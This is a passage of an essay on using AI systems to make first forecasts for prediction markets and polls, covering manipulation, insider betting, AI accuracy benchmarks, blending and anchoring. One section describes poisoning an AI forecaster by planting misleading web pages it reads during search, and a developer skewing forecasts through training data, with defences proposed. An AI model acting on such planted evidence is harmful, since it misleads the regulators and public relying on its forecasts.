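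Some genuine trades are also poor evidence of a forecast's quality. People traded more than $600 million of election contracts on Polymarket after the races had ended, according to a Wired investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). These trades can't have helped anyone predict who would win, though people can have innocent reasons to trade so late, such as selling a winning contract for 99 cents instead of waiting for the dollar. ReadWrite's *Polymarket Election Markets* (2026) raises the possibility that suspicious trading inflated the totals.

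A false forecast costs nothing in a prediction poll, but money doesn't buy extra influence. If 20 people give 10% and another gives 99%, the average rises to 14.2% while the median stays at 10%. A manipulator's obvious next step is to open many fake accounts, so the platform has to check identities or give little weight to accounts with weak records. A patient manipulator could still forecast honestly on a hundred questions and then lie on the one that matters. That would take months of work, which would probably deter manipulators more than a fee of $2.07.

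### One AI as everybody's target

If an AI makes the first forecast, manipulators can also try to mislead it by publishing web pages that it may read when it searches for evidence. In a market, they have to pay to move the price on each question, and pay again whenever someone corrects it. A single misleading page could affect fifty related forecasts, and keep affecting them every time the AI reran its search.

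Someone who pushes a market price away from the right value loses money to the traders who correct it. If someone instead misleads the AI into opening at 5% when 10% is right, correctors can still expect to earn $2.07, but the sponsor pays them. The manipulator loses nothing in the market, so Hanson and Oprea's argument no longer applies.

The AI's developer may have an interest in the answer too, especially when the question is about harm from its own products. The developer could deliberately or accidentally lower the forecast through its choice of training data or instructions, without placing a bet. Even if the AI's 2% were an honest estimate, people would have good reason to doubt it.

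One system is also easier to mislead than a crowd whose members read different things. Everyone with a stake in AI risk forecasts could target that system, and a method that worked once might work on thousands of questions. An operator could use AI systems from several developers, but this helps less if the systems share errors.

Manipulating the market and manipulating the AI can reinforce each other. If the AI uses the market price as evidence, anyone who cheaply moves the price will move the AI's forecast as well. Traders will then see what looks like independent support for the new price and be less likely to reverse it. To prevent this, the operator should have the AI make at least one forecast without seeing the price, and should publish the AI's sources so that correctors can look for planted evidence.

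### Bets on AI companies' secrets

In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to its internal investigation, had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarises the story, which Wired broke, and describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform. The analysis flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI's plans. The owners of thirteen of these wallets opened them within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's browser and bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date.

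In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts made more than $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, The Information reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th.

None of this proves that the traders were insiders. Unusual Whales looked at factors including each account's age, trading history and bet size, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A lucky newcomer could look suspicious on all three.

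Enforcement has since become much more common. In the same week as the news about OpenAI, Kalshi said it had suspended an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and reported the editor to federal regulators. GBH (2026) reported that the editor had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast, with what Kalshi called "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes.

In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using internal data to bet on the company's annual search rankings before it published them. They allege that he made about $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, has brought a parallel civil case. It argues that these contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative, so its rules against fraud apply to them, according to *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In September,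 the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Other cases concern military and political secrets. Prosecutors have charged an American soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that by late October the company had investigated dozens of bets on the midterm elections. A person familiar with the investigations said that Polymarket had referred at least two of them to the CFTC.

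It can be very hard to tell an insider from a bold trader. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large, profitable bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan, which a trader had apparently placed shortly before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, found that the trader had a long history of large, risky bets and held the Senate bets until election day instead of selling after the polls came out. Matching deposits to trades suggested that $153,000 of the Nebraska bets may have been placed after the poll was public. Two experts who reviewed the findings thought the evidence didn't strongly suggest foul play.

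### Is inside information worth the cost?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed bets on the grounds that the platform rewards people for revealing information. The argument is reasonable, but the gain in accuracy may be small if insiders wait until the last moment. Suppose a question about a product launch is open for 90 days, and the forecast stays at 50% until insiders raise it to 95% for the last 40 hours. If the launch happens, the Brier score for those hours improves from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the average over the 90 days improves only from 0.250 to 0.245.

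Insiders could contribute much more to forecasts of AI risk. An employee who had seen an unreleased model find serious flaws in banking software might know months in advance that a large attack had become more likely. But if that employee's bet moved the forecast from 10% to 30%, the price would show only that somebody might know something. A bank couldn't fix the flaws with that information, while hackers might learn there was something worth looking for. The employee would also have a reason to stay quiet until they had bet, and would then profit if nobody fixed the flaws in time.

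Manipulation can also reduce public trust in a market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran experiments in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. When there were manipulators in the market, managers made too little use of the information in prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

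Tolerating insiders probably also makes it easier to manipulate prices. If traders know that employees of AI companies are betting, an unexplained fall from 10% to 5% looks like inside information, so fewer people will bet against it, even when it was caused by a manipulator who has no such information.

For these reasons, an operator should probably bar employees of AI companies from betting on questions about their employers. It could still accept their unpaid forecasts in a prediction poll, as long as it disclosed where they worked and they revealed no secrets. The ban would lose some information, but an employee who discovers that a model is dangerous would help much more by telling a regulator or the people who can fix the problem than by betting anonymously.

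## Are AI forecasts good enough to go first, and what do they add to a crowd's?

Even if nobody manipulates an AI's first forecast, it may be too poor to be worth correcting. Until 2025, the best AI systems were clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. By the end of 2026, that gap has almost closed on ordinary questions, but AI systems still do worse than busy prediction markets.

### How an AI system makes a forecast

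Modern systems run a language model many times and combine the results. *AIA Forecaster* describes one in which several copies of a model search the news independently. Each copy chooses its next search based on what it has already found, then settles on a probability. These runs vary a lot, because one may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often such events have happened before). A supervising model then looks for where the runs disagree, searches for facts that could settle the disagreements, and gives a single probability. When the developers had a model just read all the forecasts and choose a number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

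The last step is statistical recalibration. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, for example 60% when 85% would be right, so the system pushes each forecast away from 50%. As with a crowd's average, this can make forecasts of rare events worse. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would turn a raw forecast of 10% on the cyberattack question into 3.6%, which is an improvement only if the raw forecast was too close to 50%.

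### How close the best systems are to the best people

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, makes the strongest claim of equality. ForecastBench is the institute's benchmark, and superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, so those may well be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

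*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that in October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index and superforecasters scored 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The 0.1 gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters is a difference of only 0.0006 in the Brier score.

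But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty and warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that some of the benchmark's supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from existing data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection matters for AI risk because there is no comparable historical record of AI disasters.

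Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. It scores the bots at 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each side gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results up to this summer. The last column below converts each score into the probability the bots would have put on the right answer to a yes-or-no question if the professionals had put 50% on it.

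| Season | Bots' score per question | Bots' probability, if professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove equality. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −6.5 to +6, so the bots' true equivalent could be anywhere from 47% to 53%. The best individuals still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

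Metaculus uses a team of ten bots in these comparisons. It chooses them by their results on other questions, to avoid picking bots that were lucky on the questions being compared, and takes the median of their forecasts on yes-or-no questions. In the spring, accuracy began to fall once a team grew beyond about ten bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to 44.3% in the table. A median counts every bot equally, so many weak bots can outweigh the good ones. For a first forecast, an operator would therefore do better to combine a few bots with good records than every bot it can find.

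In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, people and bots compete as individuals. Two people finished ahead of the best bot in the spring of 2026 (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), which compares such results to exhibition matches even though de Neufville works with a company that enters bots. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was citing the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people.

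### A worse forecaster can still improve a price

Markets are harder for AI systems to beat than people are. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on past Polymarket questions. Research tools improved all 12, but every model still did worse than the market's price at the time. Harford reports that AI systems have done no better or worse than the market on interest-rate decisions.

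An AI that forecasts less accurately than the market might still improve on the market's forecast when the two are blended. On 1,610 questions from liquid prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster did slightly worse than the market price, but a blend that gave it about a third of the weight beat both. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found no such gain. The market had a Brier score of 0.176 and the best single model 0.217, while the best blend scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

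A blend helps only if the two forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose that the right answer to each of four questions is 20%. The market is always five points off and the AI is always ten points off, and the blend gives the AI a third of the weight:

| Question | Market | AI | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 15% | 10% | 13.3% |
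| Average squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0022 |

The AI's errors are twice as large as the market's, but the blend is more accurate than either because their errors cancel on questions 2 and 3. If all the questions were like 1 and 4, where both are wrong in the same direction, the blend's squared error would be 0.0044 and the operator should ignore the AI.

In practice nobody knows the right answers, but the same logic works with Brier scores. If *w* is the AI's weight:

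Blend's score = (1 − *w*) × market's score + *w* × AI's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × (average squared gap between the two forecasts)

The last term is the benefit from disagreement. Tao and colleagues' best model scored 0.041 worse than the market. A blend that gave the model a third of the weight would beat the market only if the average squared gap between their forecasts exceeded 0.041 × 3/2 = 0.0615, which is a typical disagreement of about 25 percentage points. Even with a tiny weight on the model, the typical disagreement would have to exceed 20 points.

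The formula also gives a rough idea of how much the AIA Forecaster added. If a third was the best possible weight for the AI, the blend must have beaten the market by a third as much as the AI lost to it. For example, if the AI scored 0.015 worse than the market, the blend would have scored 0.005 better. That gain is useful, but most of the blend's accuracy came from the traders.

### Why the two tests disagree

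Part of the disagreement may be luck. Tao and colleagues could score only 144 questions. If their blend typically differed from the market price by seven or eight percentage points, the difference in scores would have a standard error of about 0.005, so the blend's deficit of 0.003 could easily have been a gain. They also can't have ruled out every blend, because one that gives the AI 1% of the weight scores almost the same as the market.

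The questions were different too. Tao and colleagues used markets that would close within 14 days and left out any with a price below 10% or above 90%. Traders probably follow a question most closely in its last two weeks, when news about it is frequent and they will soon be paid. An AI is more likely to notice something traders have missed on a question that attracts little attention.

The AI systems differed even more. Each agent in the AIA Forecaster chooses its own searches, and the supervisor can search again. To compare models fairly, Tao and colleagues saved the results of fixed sets of searches every two days and had each model forecast from those. When the model did much worse than the market, they attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the model never saw as to information it misread. Switching to another search service changed a model's score by up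 to 0.043, about the same as the gap between the best model and the market. Metaculus found no clear difference between search services in its spring tournament, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

If missing facts cause most of the error in an AI's forecasts, people may be able to correct them without making forecasts themselves. For example, someone who knows that an insurer has just published its losses could submit the document, and the operator could rerun the AI with it.

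How much an AI adds also depends on the age of the market price. The markets in Tao and colleagues' study scored 0.215 at the start of the period, almost the same as the best model's 0.217. Their lower score of 0.176 reflects what traders learned as the deadlines approached. An AI with this morning's news might therefore improve a week-old price quite a lot but add nothing to a current one.

When researchers test an AI on questions that have already resolved, they have to make sure that it sees only what traders could have seen. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, with filters meant to exclude later pages, the results all but revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions. Such filters can fail because a web page can keep its original date after someone has updated it with the result. Leaks like this can make an AI look as if it has information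 that the market price lacks, which is what a successful blend is supposed to show. The AIA Forecaster's developers built a system to detect leaks, and in a small live trial, where leaks were impossible, their AI was competitive with market prices. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain their whole result, but they might explain some of it.

Another possibility is that prices now reflect more of the information in AI forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it. Even if the story is true, AI systems could still be less accurate than the market on average, because a trader can choose to bet only on the questions where the price looks most wrong. Each such bet moves the price toward the AI's forecast. If many people were trading this way by September 2026, when Tao and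 colleagues began collecting data, blending AI forecasts with market prices would have improved on the prices less than it did in 2025.

The same thing would happen if an AI went first. In both tests the researchers blended the price with a forecast that the traders had not seen. Under the proposal, traders would see the AI's 10% before raising it to 20%, so their price would already take it into account. Giving the AI's 10% a third of the weight in a blend would lower the forecast to 16.7% and count the AI's evidence twice. To find out whether the AI's forecast still added anything, the operator would have to compare the accuracy of the blend with that of the price on questions where traders had seen the AI's forecast.

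### Letting the AI correct the market

An operator could also let the market go first and have the AI correct it. ForecastBench tests this on a large scale. On questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, it shows every participant a price or crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline. Participants can submit that number unchanged or try to improve it.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after correction for multiple tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day of the deadline, which participants hadn't seen. But simply submitting the older price they had seen would have earned 70.9 on the benchmark's index, and three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher.

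The institute also ran its own basic models with and without the price:

| Forecast | Index on market questions | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Ten-day-old price, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The basic models do no research, so it isn't surprising that they forecast little better than a coin flip when they aren't shown the price. More worryingly, when they are shown the price, which is already a good forecast, they make it worse on average.

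Hedging may explain some of this. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%. If a price of 2% is correct, a model that hedges to 7% without new evidence worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0025. Entries did best relative to the market where the price was most uncertain. An operator could therefore require stronger evidence before letting an AI change a price of 2% than one of 40%.

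Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the exceptions. Each beat even the later price, and each result would be significant if Dominus had tested only that one. Dominus argues that this is a fair way to judge them because other people had singled out both before the analysis. But the superforecasters' result rests on just 57 resolved questions, on which they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. They had also seen the older price, so their advantage over it shows what good correctors can add, not how well they forecast without a price to start from.

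A model can also score well on these questions by copying market prices. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A model like that would be useless as a first forecaster, because there would be no price yet to copy. An operator choosing an AI for that job should test it without showing it a price or letting it find one online.

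Revisions that make a price worse can still contain information. If an AI lowers a market's 20% to 11%, the operator could accept a third of the change and publish 17%. This is the same calculation as blending the two forecasts, so it helps when the AI's mistakes differ enough from the market's.

### Questions on which the AI should go first

There is little reason to publish an AI's forecast ahead of the price where a busy market already exists. Most questions have no such market, and Tao and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how much an AI can contribute on those. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250. The market improved on that by 0.074 and the best model by 0.033, so the model achieved a little under half the market's improvement without needing any traders. The comparison probably understates what an AI could do on a typical set of questions, because Tao and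 colleagues left out questions on which the market was already confident, and many of those would have been easy for the AI too.

Human forecasts are expensive by comparison. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while markets cover only a small number of questions of general interest. An operator interested in AI-enabled cyberattacks might want separate forecasts for banks, hospitals and power grids in twenty countries. Nobody will hire a team for each of those sixty forecasts, but an AI could easily produce them all.

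An AI's forecast is also useful where a market exists but few people trade. In the 2024 House races, a statistical model did much better than Kalshi's thin markets. If the AI's forecast and the market's are equally accurate and neither is based on the other, the blending formula gives each half the weight. The AI's forecast should get more weight if the last trade is a month old, and less as trading increases. An automated market maker that opens at the AI's forecast makes a similar adjustment as people trade, without anyone choosing weights.

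Speed is the other advantage. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. Suppose a bank announces that it lost $1.2 billion to an AI-enabled attack. By that evening, a regulator may want to know how likely it is that other banks have the same flaw. There would be no market on that question, and one that opened the next morning would need time to attract anyone who knew the answer. Even a mediocre forecast is useful if the regulator has to act before a better one is available.

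However, good results on ordinary questions may not extend to the ones policymakers most want answered. A government considering a new security rule needs a conditional forecast of how much the rule would change the chance of an attack. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to in November still thought AI systems were worse than superforecasters at conditional questions. AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. An AI can still go first on both kinds of question, but the operator should make its forecast easy to move, for example by setting liquidity low.

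## How do people judge once they have seen a machine's forecast?

An operator can make an AI's first forecast easy to move, but people who have seen it may not move it far enough. People who see a number before they estimate something tend to stay too close to it, even when they know that the number is arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring. A simple formula describes how much a shown forecast affects somebody:

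Final forecast = own view + *w* × (shown forecast − own view)

*w* is 0 for someone who ignores the shown forecast and 1 for someone who copies it. A security researcher with a *w* of 0.5 who would have put the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack at 20% will put it at 15% after seeing the AI's forecast of 10%.

Giving the AI's forecast the same weight as one's own may be quite sensible, since equal weights are best when two forecasters are equally accurate and make independent errors. Anchoring is the part of the AI's weight, *w*, that its accuracy doesn't justify. It is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how accurate the AI is on a given question.

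### Errors that averaging can't remove

Even a sensible *w* can make a crowd less accurate. Suppose that 25 people and an AI all make independent errors of the same typical size, and that each person gives the AI the same weight. If one person's squared error without the AI counts as 1, then:

One person's squared error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*²

Squared error of the average = (1 − *w*)²/25 + *w*²

| Weight on the AI | One person | Average of 25 people |
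|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

If each person gives the AI's forecast a weight of 50%, each person's squared error halves, but the crowd's becomes 6.5 times as large. Averaging removes most of the people's own errors but none of the error they took from the AI, because they all took the same share of it. The crowd would do best if each person gave the AI a weight of about 4%. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues with this pattern, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate.

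If the operator knows *w*, it can correct the crowd's average for the AI's influence. For example, if the AI says 10%, the crowd's average is 15% and *w* is 0.5, the crowd's own view must be 20%. But to estimate *w*, the operator needs forecasts from some people who haven't seen the AI's.

Anchoring does less lasting damage when people correct a forecast one after another and see only the latest number. If the AI starts at 10% and each person privately believes 20% but moves the forecast only halfway there, it goes to 15%, 17.5%, 18.8% and 19.4%. Four people are enough to bring it within one percentage point of what they believe, though many questions about AI risk won't attract four. Keeping the AI's original 10% on display might help traders resist manipulation, but it could also keep pulling their forecasts down.

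### Asking people to take a side

People can also pay too little attention to a posted number, depending on what the operator asks them.

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had football fans wager more than $20,000 over an NFL season. The researchers set the handicaps against the favourites, so a wise crowd would have backed the underdogs. Instead, the fans picked favourites 89% of the time, according to the press release *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). Fans who knew about the altered handicaps still picked favourites 83% of the time. (The release doesn't make clear whether these figures count individual bets or the majority's pick in each game.)

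The bias grew as the season went on, possibly because fans credited their intuition for wins but didn't blame it for losses. But when the researchers asked fans to estimate the winning margin instead of choosing a side, the crowd's predictions were better and showed no bias.

In the Data Colada blog post *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons attributes the bias to people's first impression of which side to back. That impression reflects only which team they expect to win, not the handicap, and they rarely abandon it. The post also describes a contest of 239 predictions at the Wharton business school. Simmons won by copying a statistical model's predictions, while every colleague who entered picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

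An operator who posts 10% for the cyberattack and asks whether that is too high or too low could have the same problem. Somebody might answer "too high" because they don't expect an attack, although they wouldn't expect one if the probability were 20% either. This is the most direct evidence against posting a number and asking people which way it is wrong. Bookmakers and exchanges do this, since every bet is for or against an event at a stated price. An automated market maker can avoid the problem by asking traders for a probability and working out the trade for them.

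*The Psychology of Second Guesses* found something similar when people revised their own estimates. The average of a person's first and second guesses is often better than the first guess. When researchers asked people whether their first guess was too high or too low, this benefit shrank, and sometimes disappeared or reversed, on most questions whose correct answers weren't extreme. It grew on questions with extreme answers. The chance of an AI disaster may well be extreme, so asking this could do less harm there, but relying on that would be risky without a test on machine forecasts.

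Another option is to ask people how much to adjust the AI's forecast for information they have and it lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves, for simplified models, that this leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast when people make random errors. An insurance analyst who gives a complete forecast of the cyberattack has to estimate how often hackers attack banks, and may get that wrong even if the AI's estimate was right. Asking the analyst only for an adjustment for how insurers report losses avoids that mistake, but it works only if the analyst can tell what the AI's forecast already takes into account.

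### Adjusting a company's sales forecasts

For decades, businesses have let people correct statistical forecasts. In many supply-chain companies, software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, and planners then adjust the numbers. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies and concluded that planners made too many adjustments.

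Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that planners' larger adjustments to sales forecasts tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

Planners probably made many of the large adjustments because they knew something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and many of the small ones out of habit. An operator could therefore ask for a reason with every correction and give little weight to small corrections without one. It should measure the size of a correction in odds, because moving a forecast from 1% to 2% adds only one percentage point but doubles the estimated risk. It should also check whether upward and downward corrections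 do equally well, since people who volunteer to correct forecasts of AI risk may be unusually worried or enthusiastic about AI.

Experts on forecasting can fall into the same habit. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying superforecasters, often tweaked an algorithm's forecasts during one tournament and finished about 35th. He would have come second if he had left them alone, by his account in Collins' *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm*. The algorithm combined other people's forecasts, so Tetlock was in effect correcting a crowd. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the evidence from the four companies.

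### Volunteers who barely listened

In 2018 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find good ways of combining human judgment with statistical models. One competing system, SAGE, showed its users a model's prediction while they forecast things like exchange rates and share prices. Over eight months, 1,085 users worked on 398 problems, and SAGE's combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group that did not see the model's predictions.

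Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, used SAGE to estimate *w*. They randomly assigned volunteers to see either a chart of past data or the same chart with a model's prediction added. The first group showed what people believed without the model, so the difference between the groups showed how far the model had moved the second. On average, *w* was only 0.14. With that *w*, people whose own forecast on the cyberattack question was 20% would move the AI's 10% to 18.6%.

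The spread of the forecasts supports this estimate. If everybody moves 14% of the way toward the same number, the variance should fall to 0.86² = 0.74 of its original value. The average variance was 0.073 without the model and 0.052 with it, so it fell to 0.71 of its original value.

Other things being equal, the better half of forecasters gave the model a weight of about 15% and the weaker half about 7%. The better half also recognised more accurately when the model would help. Both groups trusted it more when it supported what they already believed. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that people's existing beliefs influenced them more than anchoring did, but they can't tell whether people were confident in their own views or distrusted the model.

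On some questions, volunteers seemed to anchor on the model's prediction. When they forecast the exchange rate of the South Korean won, those without the model moved toward the right answer over time, while those who could see the model stayed closer to its prediction.

The 14% figure is now mostly of historical interest, because SAGE's models only extended patterns in past data and sometimes did worse than the people who saw their forecasts. In simulations based on the volunteers' behaviour, giving more weight to a weak model made forecasts worse. Most people should give much more than 14% weight to an AI that forecasts as well as a superforecaster, but they may give it too much because it can argue fluently for its forecast.

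### Chatbots that help people forecast

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people a chatbot to consult while they made forecasts in November 2023. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a much weaker chatbot, told not to forecast. Everyone forecast the same six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December.

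People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased one made errors 28% smaller. This is surprising, because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. It overestimated the number of arrivals by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated it by 20%. The conversation evidently helped people in some way other than giving them an accurate number to copy.

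One question distorted the comparison. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and some people may have given Bitcoin's price instead. Answers from people with the biased assistant were far higher, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. Without that question, the errors were as follows, in standard deviations of the control group's errors:

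| Assistant | Average person's error | Crowd's error, using medians |
|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot without forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error, as one would expect if people had adopted the same mistake. The good assistant made both individuals and the crowd more accurate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers five questions and the researchers dropped a sixth after seeing the data. When all six are included, the crowd with the biased assistant did best. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the assistants did not consistently harm the crowd. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and people could consult theirs at any time, so we can't tell from it whether forecasting first would have helped.

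In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on other tasks, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI systems, but the pattern could become more relevant as AI improves, because people will more often be correcting a forecaster better than themselves. An operator can guard against this by recording how often each person's corrections help.

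### Does money prevent anchoring?

People who bet their own money have a reason to resist anchoring, because it can lose them money. But the fans Simmons and colleagues studied had money at stake all season and their bias got worse, although it was toward favourites, not the posted number.

With an automated market maker, traders also lose little expected profit by anchoring on the AI's forecast. With *b* = $100, a trader who moves the AI's 10% to the correct 20% can expect to gain $4.44, while one who stops at 15% can expect $3.54. Whoever finishes the correction can then expect only $0.90, so there is little reason for anyone to look at the question again.

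In principle, one trader who doesn't anchor and has enough money, such as a professional bettor, can correct a market's price. Questions that attract little trading may have no such trader. Anchoring could be one reason prices recovered so slowly after Rasooly and Rozzi pushed them on Manifold, although their experiment can't separate it from other explanations.

Chakravorti and colleagues come closest to testing people who trade against AI for money. They trained software agents on 402 attempts to replicate published social science studies. The agents then traded alongside people in markets on whether 30 more findings would replicate. People had $25 to invest in each market and could keep what they earned if they made at least three trades. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets with agents alone, but not in marketing or education. In surveys, people said they had traded mainly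 on their beliefs about the research rather than to make the most profit.

This suggests that people brought their own information and didn't just follow the agents' price. But with five findings in each of six fields, luck could account for many of the differences. The experiment also didn't measure how much the agents' price influenced people, which would require showing different prices to people who otherwise had the same information.

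### Asking people before showing them the forecast

The simplest protection is to collect a private forecast from each person before revealing the AI's. If people then revise their forecasts, the size of the revision shows how much they rely on the AI.

The evidence that order matters is indirect. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read background information, saw a deliberately high or low number either before or after it, and then estimated a quantity. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from that number to the true value when they saw the number first, and 68% of the way when they saw it second. If the effect were the same for the cyberattack forecast and 20% were right, people would say 15.1% if they saw the AI's 10% before the evidence and 16.8% if they saw it after. Reading the evidence first would therefore remove only about a third of the error. Writing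 down a forecast before seeing the AI's should protect people better, since the AI can't influence a forecast they have already submitted.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an online game in which participants play city managers. They make a forecast, see advice from an AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. This can measure how much weight people give to advice, but because everybody forecasts before seeing it, it can't show what they would have forecast if they had seen the AI's advice first. No published experiment seems to vary this order for AI forecasts.

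People who have to forecast first may also cling to their own answer. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants estimated sale prices and then made a joint decision with an AI. When the AI gave no explanation, they stayed closer to their own first estimates. A common type of explanation, which lists how much each fact raised or lowered the AI's estimate, tended to draw them toward that estimate instead, but a modified version did not.

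Publishing the AI's reasons can increase anchoring on its number. An operator could instead publish only the reasons and let people come up with their own numbers. One-sided reasons could still mislead them, and nobody appears to have tested this approach on forecasts. The biased assistant's success in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial gives some hope that discussion helps even when the AI's numbers are poor, but that assistant did offer numbers, so the trial did not test reasons alone.

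*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions and found that seeing other people's answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd's answers worse. Hiding the running average prevents this, but it also stops people from building on each other's evidence. The operator could hide the average at first, then reveal it along with everyone's reasons in a second round.

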